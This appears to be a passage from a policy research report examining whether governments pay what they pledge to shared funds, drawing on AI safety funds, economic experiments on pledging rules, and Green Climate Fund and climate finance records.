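The $3 billion is a fundraising target, not a pledge. If three governments pledged $100 million each and paid on time, their delivery ratio would be 1.0, even though the fund would have only a tenth of its target. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) still treated the fund as a proposal in July. It is unconfirmed whether any government has pledged money to it.

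The proposed $3 billion is large compared with what governments already give the UN. It is almost 90% of the organisation's regular budget for 2026, which is about $3.45 billion. Guterres argued that the sum was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, but companies have no duty to contribute. He will leave office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the fundraising.

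Some of the money could still help with safety. The UN panel's report found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The fund could train people to do this, but it could also spend everything on computing for hospitals and schools, which may be a better use of the money in many countries. A government's payment to the fund would therefore be weak evidence that it is willing to pay for safety testing.

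### Current AI

Current AI, another fund with broad aims, had $400 million in pledges from governments, foundations and companies when it launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founders wanted to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The fund supports AI in the public interest, including open datasets, open-source tools and ways of holding AI systems accountable. Only the accountability work is close to safety work.

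There is no confirmed figure for how much of the $400 million pledged to Current AI it has received or spent. Even a total for receipts would not show whether its backers were keeping their promises unless they also published when each payment was due. Governments, foundations and companies may pay at different rates, so judging the governments would require a separate schedule and payment record for each government.

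## Experiments on whether pledges predict payment

Most AI safety pledges lack either a payment schedule or a payment record, so nobody can work out how much of the promised money has arrived. In a laboratory, researchers can record what each person promises and then pays. They can also run the same situation with and without a particular rule, which nobody can do with a real treaty. But the participants are usually students playing for about €20.

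### Pledge and review

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a central feature of the Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own pledge and the others review it. The 195 participants were students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and played in groups of five.

Each player had five black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each. Players could keep their chips as money or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip earned €0.05 for each of the five players. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, so the risk reached zero only if the group contributed all 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it couldn't reduce the risk without contributing red ones.

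Above the 50-chip mark, a red chip costs its owner €1 and returns an average of €0.45 to the owner (€0.05 from the payment and €0.40 from the lower risk) and €2.25 to the five players together. This is close to the five-state example, where a dollar returned 40 cents to the state that paid it and two dollars to the group. If all five players contribute everything, each receives €24, which includes a fixed €19 to cover possible losses. If nobody contributes, each receives €14.50.

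The instructions did not mention climate change. Each player first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Players then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds, seeing the results of the first before deciding on the second. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, one without a review and three in which players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"). Players gave the grades after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings. Nine groups played the version with a review between rounds, and ten played each of the others.

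Barrett (2015) gives the group averages in the slides of a talk, *Design of a Climate Agreement*. Dividing the average contribution by the average pledge gives a delivery ratio for each version.

| Version | Target | Pledged | Contributed | Lowest and highest group | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 35 and 78 | 0.78 |
| Review after pledges | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 54 and 85 | 0.71 |
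| Review between rounds | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 30 and 92 | 0.76 |
| Review at the end | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 25 and 95 | 0.75 |

In every version, the average group pledged less than its target and contributed less than it pledged. Reviews led groups to pledge about 9 to 17 more chips, but contributions rose by only 5 to 11, and none of these increases in contributions was statistically significant at the usual level. The increase with a review at the end came closest to significance. Contributions were 19% higher than without a review, which lowered the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%.

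The groups without a review had the highest delivery ratio even though they contributed the least. The differences between the ratios are small and could be due to chance, but they illustrate why a delivery ratio can mislead on its own. If a review leads states to pledge more, the ratio can fall even if they pay slightly more.

Barrett and Dannenberg also found that the effect of a review shrank from targets to pledges to contributions. Reviews after the pledges or at the end led players to propose targets about 13 chips higher. Players pledged 0.21 of a chip more for each extra chip in the group's target, and contributed 0.31 of a chip more for each extra chip they pledged. At these rates, a target 13 chips higher would correspond to about 2.7 more chips pledged and 0.8 more contributed per player. Contributions rose more with players' expectations, by 0.77 of a chip for each additional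 chip they expected the others to give on average. Pledges may therefore be useful partly because they make other people expect payment.

Small pledges predicted contributions better than large ones. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes gave very few chips. The players seem to have understood this. The grades they gave one another between rounds depended on chips contributed, and pledges had no measurable effect. At the end, between two players who had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got a worse grade.

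The make-up of the group mattered more than the review. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those had a player who gave five or fewer in the first round. The six groups that ended with 50 or fewer had an average of 1.7 such players, and the other members responded by cutting their own contributions in the second round. Those six groups had pledged an average of 74.5 chips, and contributing that much would have given them about an even chance of avoiding the loss. With what they actually contributed, the loss was certain.

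### What people say they would pay

Players in Magdeburg knew they would soon be deciding about real money. Survey respondents often know that nobody will collect what they say they would pay, and they tend to overstate the amount. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and they study it because surveys are often the only way to estimate the value of things that nobody sells, such as a coastline free of oil.

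For many years, the standard estimate came from a 2005 review by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. It covered 28 studies with 83 comparisons between what people said they would pay and what they paid when asked in the same way. The stated amount was 2.6 times the actual amount on average, but a few extreme results raised that figure. The median was 1.35, which corresponds to a delivery ratio of 0.74. The ratio of stated to actual payment ranged from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said, to 25.

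People also overstated by a larger proportion when the sums were larger. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who said they would pay about $7 would actually pay just under $4 (54%), while people who said about $27 would pay about $10 (39%). This result can't be extrapolated to a $10 million pledge, but it gives no reason to expect people to be more accurate about larger sums.

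*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) updated the estimate with 131 studies. It found that people said they would spend about twice as much as they did, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a separate analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, also found a factor of two.

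Researchers can shrink the gap by changing how they ask. In Penn and Hu's data, asking people how certain they were of their answers reduced it by 99%, and stressing that honest answers mattered reduced it by 95%. Warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate reduced it by 41%, though the evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve articles that had measured the effect of a warning and published its wording. The warning clearly worked in only three. For a government, the nearest equivalent to asking how certain people are is asking whether the money is already in a budget.

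A survey respondent who will never get a bill has little reason to answer carefully. A government negotiating over a shared fund may be tempted to understate how much it values the work and let others pay more, if its share of the cost depends on the value it states. Economists have proposed several rules to deal with one or both problems.

### Collecting only if the total is reached

A fund can set a threshold and return all contributions if the total falls short. Suppose the five states set theirs at $50 million, so that the programme goes ahead only if each pays $10 million. If the other four pay, the fifth gains $10 million by paying and nothing by refusing, because the programme would not go ahead without it. It therefore has no reason to free ride. It also has no reason to fear being the only one to pay, because it would get its money back instead of losing $6 million as in the original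 example.

With a lower threshold, states are again tempted not to pay. If the threshold is $30 million, three of the five states can meet it. Each of those three would gain $2 million and each of the other two $12 million, so every state would rather be one of the two that don't pay.

Even the $50 million threshold works only if the states believe it will be enforced. Once four have paid $40 million in total, each of them would gain $6 million by going ahead without the fifth, so the fifth may expect them to do that and not pay. The refund rule therefore has to be hard to change. The threshold also has to be met in cash, not pledges, or a state could help to reach it with a pledge and then not pay.

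In an experiment by McEvoy (2008), contributions to the shared good increased significantly when a coalition could form only if everyone joined. That supports a threshold requiring everybody, though it doesn't isolate the effect of a refund. Walker (2011) ran a field experiment in Ghana with a threshold of this kind. People whose peers trusted them more contributed more, and new migrants and members of ethnic minorities contributed more than people with higher status and a longer history in the community. Newcomers may have been paying partly to gain standing, and a government new to AI safety might have a similar motive. These results are about who gives, though, and it is unconfirmed how much a refund would increase contributions from governments.

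### Matching what others pay

Matching raises the return on each contribution. In the five-state example, a state gets back 40 cents for each dollar it pays. If an outside donor adds $1.60 to every dollar, the programme grows by $2.60 and the state gets back $1.04, so paying becomes worthwhile whatever the other states do. Any match above $1.50 per dollar would work, but the donor would need more than $75 million to match $50 million in contributions.

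The states could instead match one another's payments. If each of the other four adds 40 cents whenever a state pays a dollar, the total is again $2.60. But a promise to match is itself a pledge, and a state that doubts the others will honour it can count on only 40 cents back for each dollar it pays.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using quadratic financing to fund AI safety research. Governments would charge AI developers a compulsory fee based on the risk of a catastrophe and use some of the money to match the developers' own spending on safety research. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no match. Projects that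 many developers support get a larger match because research useful to only one company should not need public money.

The method also rewards cheating, because two companies can fund each other's projects to collect a bigger match, and one company can pose as several. Trout acknowledges both risks and suggests basic defences, and writes that the available studies agree with the theory but that the method needs more tests. The proposal relies on a government that can compel developers to pay the fee, and no authority above states can do this.

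### One commitment for everyone, set by the lowest proposal

Negotiators can also agree that every state will pay the lowest amount that any of them proposes. Suppose all five states take part and four propose $10 million. If the fifth proposes $9 million, every state pays $9 million and the programme shrinks by $5 million. The fifth state saves $1 million but loses $2 million of benefit, so it ends up $1 million worse off. It does better to propose the full $10 million, and it takes no risk in doing so because no other state can pay less than it does.

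*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested this rule in Munich with groups of four students. The players differed in how much money they started with and how much they gained from the shared project. They first chose whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals and could then commit to an agreement. Everyone then decided how much to invest. Each person played five rounds in changing groups, and the computer picked one round at random for payment.

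In some groups, players negotiated but each set only their own commitment. Others tried to agree unanimously on a package with a separate amount for each player, and the remaining groups used the lowest-proposal rule. In half of these treatments, the computer made players invest at least what they had committed, while in the rest they could break their promises freely. The table gives the results as a percentage of the investment that would have been best for the group, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out of the negotiation.

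| What players negotiated | Committed, enforced | Invested, enforced | Committed, not enforced | Invested, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| A tailored package | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| The lowest proposal for all | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

The individual commitments are the closest to ordinary government pledges. When these commitments were not enforced, players promised much more than when they were binding (65% against 40%) and invested less (34% against 45%), as one would expect if some of the promises were insincere. Investments came to about half of the amount promised, compared with two thirds under the lowest-proposal rule. Both ratios are rough, because the investments include money from players who had promised nothing.

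Players under the lowest-proposal rule invested more without enforcement than players in the other two designs did with it. Enforcement also helped most under this rule, adding 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for individual commitments and 14 for tailored packages. Tailored packages did badly mainly because only 43% of the negotiations over them produced an agreement. The negotiations that did produce one reached 87% of the best level.

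Under a demanding rule, players may refuse to join but still benefit from what the others invest. In the five-state example, a state that stayed out while the other four paid would gain $16 million instead of $10 million. In Munich, players stayed out less often than self-interest would predict. With enforcement, 82% joined under the lowest-proposal rule, compared with 83% when they could set their own commitments.

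The rule did better than tailored packages because it was simpler. When Schmidt and Ockenfels ran the enforced version with four identical players, the two designs did about equally well, at 57% and 58%, because an equal split was an obvious package to agree on. Individual commitments still came last, at 41%.

Among real states, the one that cares least would set the contribution for everyone. A state that got back only 10 cents from each dollar paid into the programme would propose zero, because even if all five members paid a dollar, it would get back only 50 cents. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore favour starting with a smaller club of willing states. They also suggest that some funds could set a common percentage of GDP instead of a common amount. That would suit the GDP formula that Adan and colleagues proposed for the AI institutes' network, because members would negotiate only one number.

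### A deposit that non-payers lose

A tied-hands penalty gives a state a reason to pay, but somebody has to collect it, and governments rarely let others fine them. In *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), published two years later as *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt suggested collecting the penalty in advance, as a deposit. Each state first decides whether to pay the deposit to a neutral body such as the World Bank. If all of them do, each then gets its deposit back only if it pays its full contribution. If any state declines to pay the deposit, the neutral body refunds the others and no one is committed.

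The deposit has to exceed the net cost of contributing. If a state contributes c dollars and receives bc in benefits from that contribution, the deposit must be larger than (1 − b)c. In the five-state example, b is 0.4 and c is $10 million, so the deposit must exceed $6 million, the same threshold as for any other penalty.

Once each of the five states has deposited $7 million, a state that breaks its pledge ends up $1 million worse off than if it had paid. With a deposit of only $5 million, it would still be $1 million better off breaking its pledge.

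Depositing is also safe, because a state gets its money back if another refuses, apart from a possible administration fee. A state that refuses cannot free ride on the others' deposits, because its refusal cancels everyone's commitment. The arrangement can still fail if two or more states expect one another to refuse, since none of them can save it alone and so none has a reason to deposit. One state that places no value on the work can also block it for the rest.

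The neutral body needs little power, since it only has to refuse to return money it already holds. Each state can be responsible for proving that it has paid. The main practical problem is that a state with a $7 million deposit and a $10 million contribution needs $17 million at once. Gerber and Wichardt suggest collecting contributions in stages and returning the deposit after each. If the five states paid $2 million a year for five years, a deposit slightly above $1.2 million would be enough each year. But each state would then be free to drop out at the next stage.

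Gerber and Wichardt's argument is purely theoretical. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested a similar scheme in the laboratory, in which an agreement formed once enough players had joined and paid a deposit. This rule avoids giving any one state a veto, but it lets states that stay out benefit for free. In later experiments, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that deposits could increase contributions to the shared good, even when players were unsure how much they would benefit from it.

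Deposits also helped when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable, which the theory does not predict. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that paying any deposit helps players coordinate. In Quek's experiments on diplomatic signals, costs that a state could later recover also raised its credibility, even when they were low. A $5 million deposit might therefore help among the five states, even though it is below the threshold.

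Who pays for enforcement may also matter. Contributions fell when McEvoy let coalition members break their commitments and made them pay for the enforcement needed to prevent it. Fewer coalitions are worth joining if members have to pay for enforcement as well as the shared work. A refundable deposit would add almost no cost for members who keep their commitments.

### Asking states what a facility is worth

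These rules assume that the states already know the project is worth building. If each state knows only its own benefit, someone has to ask each one how much it would benefit, and the states may not answer honestly. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a mechanism under which each state does best by answering honestly.

Suppose three states are considering a $90 million AI testing facility and would split the cost equally. State A values it at $50 million, State B at $35 million and State C at $15 million. Under Clarke's rule, they build it if their reported values total more than the cost. The reported values here total $100 million, so they build. A state whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others.

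| State | Value | Share of cost | Net benefit before tax | Tax | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | $30m | $20m | $10m | $10m |
| B | $35m | $30m | $5m | $0 | $5m |
| C | $15m | $30m | −$15m | $0 | −$15m |

Without A's report, the facility would be rejected, because C's loss of $15 million exceeds B's gain of $5 million. A's report changes the decision, so A pays a tax of $10 million, the amount by which B and C together would be better off without the facility. Removing either B or C from the calculation would not change the decision, so neither pays a tax.

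No state can gain by being the only one to lie. If A overstates its value, the states still build the facility and A's tax is still $10 million. If A understates its value enough to stop the project, it gives up a final gain of $10 million. C can stop the project by reporting that the facility is worth nothing to it, but it would then owe $25 million in tax, equal to the combined gain that A and B would miss. That is more than the $15 million C loses if the facility is built.

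C's best option is to stay out. The mechanism makes C report honestly if it takes part, but taking part would lose it $15 million, and no one can force a sovereign state to join. A and B together gain $25 million before tax, so they could afford to pay C $15 million to join. But if C knows that they will cover any loss, it has a reason to claim a larger one.

The $10 million tax also unbalances the budget, because the states pay $100 million for a facility that costs $90 million. If they give the surplus to C, C's loss falls to $5 million, but C can then break even by reporting a value of $10 million instead of $15 million. The states would still build the facility, but A's tax would rise to $15 million, and C would receive all of it. To keep everyone honest, the states have to give the tax to someone who cannot affect its size, such as a charity outside the group, and few finance ministers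 would want to justify that payment to their legislature.

Splitting the cost in proportion to reported values would balance the budget and leave every state better off if they all told the truth. A would pay $45 million, B $31.5 million and C $13.5 million. But A could report a value of only $41 million. The reported total would be $91 million, so the states would still build, and A would pay about $40.5 million. B and C have the same incentive, and if all three understate their values by a fifth, the total falls to $80 million, less than the $90 million cost, and they abandon a facility worth $100 million to them.

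So the states cannot be sure of building every worthwhile project while also getting honest reports, voluntary participation and a balanced budget. Economists proved general versions of this result in the 1970s and 1980s. In practice, governments usually give up on honest reports and negotiate their shares of the cost, which leaves each free to understate its need for the project.

Allies can also exploit Clarke's rule. If B reports $45 million instead of $35 million, its reported gain cancels out C's loss, so A no longer changes the decision and pays no tax. The lie costs B nothing, and A could do the same for B on the next project.

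### From students to finance ministries

The sums in these experiments were small. A player in Magdeburg could have earned at most €38.50, and players in Munich earned an average of €19.91 for about 90 minutes. Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than other people in saying what they would spend. Murphy and colleagues found more overstatement in studies with students, but could not tell whether the students or the setting caused it, because those studies also took place in classrooms and laboratories.

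Researchers disagree about whether real money changes behaviour at all, since some recent studies found no significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes for some outcomes. Fitzgerald (2024) argues in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* that these comparisons do not measure the kind of bias that matters in most modern experiments.

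A bigger difference is that the student who pledged chips also decided, minutes later, whether to contribute them. In a government, a minister makes the pledge, a legislature votes on the money, and a different party may be in power when payment is due. No budget process or election could interrupt a payment in the laboratory, so the delivery ratios measured there may overestimate what governments would pay.

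Other differences could instead make governments more likely than the players to keep their promises. The players in Munich were anonymous and changed groups after every round, so breaking a promise had no later consequences for them. Governments deal with one another for decades, and an ally that fails to pay may face complaints about it in talks on other subjects. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the ratio of 0.75 from Magdeburg can't be used as a forecast for an AI fund. The ranking of different rules is more likely to hold, because each comparison kept the players and the stakes the same, but Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that a new negotiating style would not automatically produce more cooperation.

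Barrett and Dannenberg point out that their players saw every contribution and made all their pledges in the same unit. Countries' climate pledges are much harder to compare, and so are AI safety pledges that mix cash, staff time and computing credits. Free riding also generally gets worse in larger groups, and the UN's AI panel has 193 potential funders.

The test closest to real diplomacy is *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022), which simulated climate conferences with student associations at six universities in Germany and Switzerland. At each university, 20 delegates prepared to represent ten countries in two committees, then negotiated for a day under UN-style rules. One committee set a non-binding common goal and let each country choose its own binding emissions cuts. The other negotiated a single carbon price for every country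 that supported the resolution.

The common price led to average cuts of about 20% over 2030 to 2050, compared with about 5% for individual commitments. There were only six conferences, and the difference was statistically significant for 2050 but not for the whole period. Countries that chose their own cuts fell well short of the goal they had just jointly adopted. More surprisingly, 93% of countries supported the resolution in the committees with a common price, compared with 80% in the others. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often used their votes to bargain for a lower price instead of staying out.

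The common price came with a border tax to stop industry from moving to countries without the price, so part of the higher support may have come from countries' wish to avoid the tax. The delegates, whose average age was 22, took their roles seriously, and most of their individual commitments were close to the real pledges of the countries they represented. But they were not officials, and the conferences ended before anyone had to carry out a commitment. Hofmann and colleagues use "actual" reductions to mean commitments that they told the delegates to treat as binding. Their results are evidence about which rule produces larger commitments, but they don't show whether governments would honour those commitments.

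## Climate finance: pledged, agreed and paid

The Green Climate Fund publishes how much each contributor has pledged, how much is covered by a signed agreement and how much has been paid. AI pledges lack such a record. Governments created the Fund under the UN climate convention in 2010 to finance projects in developing countries that cut emissions or help people adapt to a warmer climate. It is the largest UN climate fund and has raised money in three rounds, with pledges starting in 2014, 2019 and 2023.

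The totals below come from the Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026), which covers payments up to 31 July 2026.

| Round | Pledged | Signed | Paid | Paid ÷ pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $9,322m | $9,311m | $9,311m | 0.999 |
| 2019 | $9,868m | $9,868m | $9,845m | 0.998 |
| 2023 (runs to the end of 2027) | $10,498m | $10,009m | $5,521m | 0.53 |

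On these figures, governments paid almost everything they pledged in the first two rounds. In the 2014 round, Peru never signed an agreement for its $6 million pledge, and Colombia signed for only $0.8 million of its $6 million. The gap in the 2019 round is the last €20 million of Italy's pledge.

The 0.53 for the 2023 round is not a delivery ratio, because some of the money is not due yet and the status report gives no due dates. If governments owed four equal payments, one each December, half the total would have been due by July 2026 and the delivery ratio would be 1.05. If the payments were due each January, three quarters would have been due and the ratio would be 0.70. Among individual countries, Sweden has paid its whole pledge, Germany half and Italy nothing.

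"Paid" includes promissory notes, which are written promises to hand over cash when the Fund asks for it. By 31 March 2026 the Fund had received $23.1 billion over the three rounds, but only $17.8 billion of it in cash, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline* (2026). Most governments pledge in their own currency, so the dollar value of their contributions depends on exchange rates. At the rates the Fund set when governments pledged, the same contributions would have been worth $24.5 billion. The Fund had paid out only $6.6 billion to projects by the end of April, partly because projects draw their money over several years.

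### The pledges that left the table

The Fund's totals leave out most of the money that governments pledged and then cancelled, the largest part of which was American. Barack Obama's administration pledged $3 billion in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when it left office in January 2017. Donald Trump's administration paid nothing more and made no pledge in 2019. Joe Biden's administration paid another $1 billion in 2023. It offered no new money at that October's pledging conference, citing "uncertainty in our budget processes", according to the Bangkok Post's *US offers no new cash to climate fund for developing world*. Two months later it pledged a further $3 billion but paid none of it.

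In early 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the outstanding $4 billion. No country had cancelled a pledge to the Fund before, according to e-mc2.gr's *After US cuts cash, Green Climate Fund head urges others*. On 8 January 2026 the United States left the Fund and gave up its board seat, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026).

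The United States pledged $6 billion in all and paid $2 billion, a delivery ratio of 0.33. The Fund's status report, however, lists it as having pledged $2 billion in 2014, $1 billion less than it pledged that year, and paid $2 billion. Adding back the $1 billion brings total pledges for the 2014 round to $10.3 billion, the figure given in Climate Funds Update's *Green Climate Fund*, and lowers the round's delivery ratio from 0.999 to 0.90.

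Britain's cancellation came later and was in some ways more surprising, because Britain had signed an agreement. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government pledged £1,623 million to the Green Climate Fund in 2023. The Fund's *Contribution Agreement with the United Kingdom (GCF-2)* (2024) dates from December of that year, five months after Labour took office. On 12 May 2026 Britain told the Fund that it would pay only £815 million. It had paid £655 million by the end of July, leaving about £160 million to pay.

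A Labour government signed the agreement and then halved the contribution, so an election can't explain this cut. *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* (Gabbatiss, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Fund's director linked the decision to Britain's wish to spend more on security. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026) called the breach of a signed agreement "unprecedented" and described the money as a debt.

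The Fund has so far treated Britain's shortfall as a smaller pledge and expects to amend the agreement to match what Britain is willing to pay. At the board meeting that followed, the member from Ghana, speaking for African negotiators, proposed adding a policy on arrears to the agenda. According to GCFWatch's *Daily Updates* (2026), the board postponed the discussion to its next meeting. A signed agreement constrains a government only if breaking it has consequences, and Britain has faced none beyond criticism.

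Governments originally pledged about $13.5 billion in the 2023 round, including $3 billion that the United States has since cancelled. Subtracting that $3 billion and the British cut of about $1 billion leaves $9.5 billion. The round's delivery ratio therefore can't exceed about 0.70, even if every other government pays in full.

### Who decides whether $100 billion arrived?

Contributions to the Fund count towards a much bigger promise. In 2009 developed countries said they would mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. They later extended the goal to 2025.

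The OECD has tracked this money since 2015, at the donors' request. It counted $83 billion for 2020 and $90 billion for 2021. In May 2024 it reported that developed countries had first met the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. Its totals for the next two years were $132.8 billion and $136.7 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The five years add up to $558 billion, compared with the $500 billion promised.

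Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025*, written with the aid group CARE, put the real value of climate finance in 2022 at only $28 billion to $35 billion. The biggest reason this is lower than the OECD's figure is the treatment of loans. The OECD counts a loan at face value, although the borrower has to repay it, while Oxfam counts only its grant equivalent, the part that amounts to a gift.

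Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 2% interest, when a normal rate would be 5%. It receives $2 million a year and then its $100 million back. At a 5% discount rate, those payments are worth about $77 million today, so the government has given away about $23 million. If it had charged 5%, it would have given away nothing. The OECD would have counted $100 million in both cases.

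A country that borrows $100 million for a wind farm has the full $100 million to build with, even if it must repay all of it. The OECD's total, which counts loans at face value, is therefore a better guide than Oxfam's to how much money developing countries can invest. Oxfam's total better reflects how much donors have given up, which matters more for testing whether governments pay for a shared good.

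Oxfam also reduces the total because donors sometimes count a whole project as climate finance when only part of it concerns the climate. Its separate complaint, that donors relabel existing aid, is harder to quantify. Donors promised "new and additional" money, but climate spending takes up about a quarter of their aid budgets. If a government moves $1 billion of aid from schools to flood defences, its climate finance rises by $1 billion but its total aid stays the same. Donors never agreed on a baseline for judging whether that breaks the promise.

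There is also a gap between commitments and payments. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched official records of climate projects to the payments made for them. Four totals for 2024 show how much the result depends on the rule used to calculate it.

| What counts, for 2024 | Total |
|---|---|
| Public money, export credits and private money that public money attracted (OECD) | $136.7bn |
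| Public money, mostly at the point of commitment (OECD) | $101.6bn |
| Public money traced to a payment (Rivera and colleagues) | $60.4bn |
| Grant equivalent of climate-related money (Oxfam) | $33bn–$45bn |

The last figure comes from Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*, and the others from Rivera and colleagues. Dividing $60.4 billion by $101.6 billion gives 0.59, but this is not a delivery ratio either, because donors commit money to a project in one year and pay it over many. Some 2024 payments therefore settled older commitments. Rivera and colleagues estimate that $13 billion to $16 billion of the $41 billion gap has yet to be paid. Another $11.9 billion is in the OECD's total but not in the providers' own project records. Four development banks do not publish what they paid for individual projects, so the amount paid could be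 higher than $60.4 billion.

Both rich and developing countries own the development banks, so the OECD credits developed countries with a share of each bank's lending. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* attributes to developed countries $50.5 billion of the banks' $71.3 billion in climate finance for 2024. Much of that lending draws on money the banks borrowed from investors, so a donor can be credited with far more than it has paid in.

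A donor can defend any of these rules, but governments did not choose one when they announced the $100 billion in 2009. The parties to the Paris Agreement still have not agreed on a definition of climate finance, so each country decides much of what it reports. Governments also did not set a share of the $100 billion for each country, so even when the total fell short in 2020 and 2021, no single government had missed a payment it had promised.

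Governments planning an AI safety fund could avoid most of this dispute by deciding three things before they name a sum: whether a donated hour of computing counts at its list price or its cost, whether a contribution counts when a government announces it or when it pays, and which earlier budget is the baseline for new money. After the announcement, each donor has a reason to favour the rule that makes its own contribution look largest.

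### The $300 billion goal

In November 2024, at the COP29 climate summit in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on all public and private sources to raise the total to $1.3 trillion. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), a UN committee is expected to make the first official assessment of results in 2028.

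Most donors' multi-year pledges ran out in 2025, and by November 2026 only five countries had announced new ones. Britain was the only major donor among them, and it is roughly halving its annual climate finance. Germany, France and Japan had not set out their plans. Pledges of public money directly from governments fell from about $42 billion to just under $12 billion a year, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026).

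Payments may not fall as far as pledges. A government can keep spending without a published target, and some of the missing pledges may be late. But countries that have since cut their aid budgets, or plan to, provided 64% of the climate finance that came directly from governments in 2024. The World Bank, whose lending also counts, dropped its 45% target for climate finance in 2026.

Pledges to a smaller fund, the Adaptation Fund, are also far below its target. The fund aims to raise at least $1.2 billion over 2026 to 2029. At the COP31 summit in Türkiye, five countries and the Brussels region had pledged about $50 million by 17 November (Jamaica Gleaner, *$50million and counting*, 2026), or 4% of the target.

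### Holding back money when a large donor defaults

Some multilateral funds have a pro rata clause, under which donors may respond to a large donor's arrears by holding back the same proportion of their own contributions until it pays. The exact terms vary. One such fund is the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. By October, it had close to $4.4 billion in pledges for July 2026 to June 2030, according to allAfrica's *Global Biodiversity Fund Receives $60 Million in New Pledges*.

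Suppose a fund has $1 billion in pledges, $300 million from one large donor and $700 million from the others. If the large donor withholds half of its pledge, the fund loses $150 million. If a clause then lets the other donors withhold half of theirs, and they all do, the fund loses another $350 million, for a total of $500 million.

| | No clause | Clause used in full |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the fund | $150m | $500m |
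| Large donor's net gain from withholding, if it values each dollar in the fund at 40 cents | $90m | −$50m |
| The same, if it values each dollar at 10 cents | $135m | $100m |

A large donor that values each dollar at 40 cents saves $150 million by withholding. Without the clause, it loses only $60 million of benefit, so it gains by withholding, but with the clause it loses $200 million and does better to keep its pledge.

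At 10 cents, the donor withholds with or without the clause, so the clause only increases the shortfall, from $150 million to $500 million. Most of that $500 million would have come from governments that were willing to pay.

The clause deters a donor from defaulting only if the donor values each dollar in the fund at more than its own share of the pledges. A donor responsible for 5% of the fund has to value each dollar at more than 5 cents, and one responsible for 30% at more than 30 cents. The clause is therefore least effective on the largest donors, whose defaults do the most harm.

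The clause is also worth having only if it prevents most defaults. Without the clause, if the large donor defaults in 10 years out of 100, the fund loses an average of $15 million a year. With the clause, each default costs the fund $500 million, so the average loss is lower only if the donor defaults in fewer than 3 years out of 100.

The American record suggests that donors would find it difficult to make one another pay by threatening to withhold their own contributions. In the 2014 round of the Green Climate Fund, the United States left a third of its pledge, $1 billion, unpaid. The other donors paid nearly all of theirs. If they had also held back a third, about $2.4 billion, the Fund would have lost $3.4 billion in total. The threat of a smaller Fund would have done little to persuade an administration that, on leaving the Fund, said it would "no longer fund radical organizations" of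 this kind.

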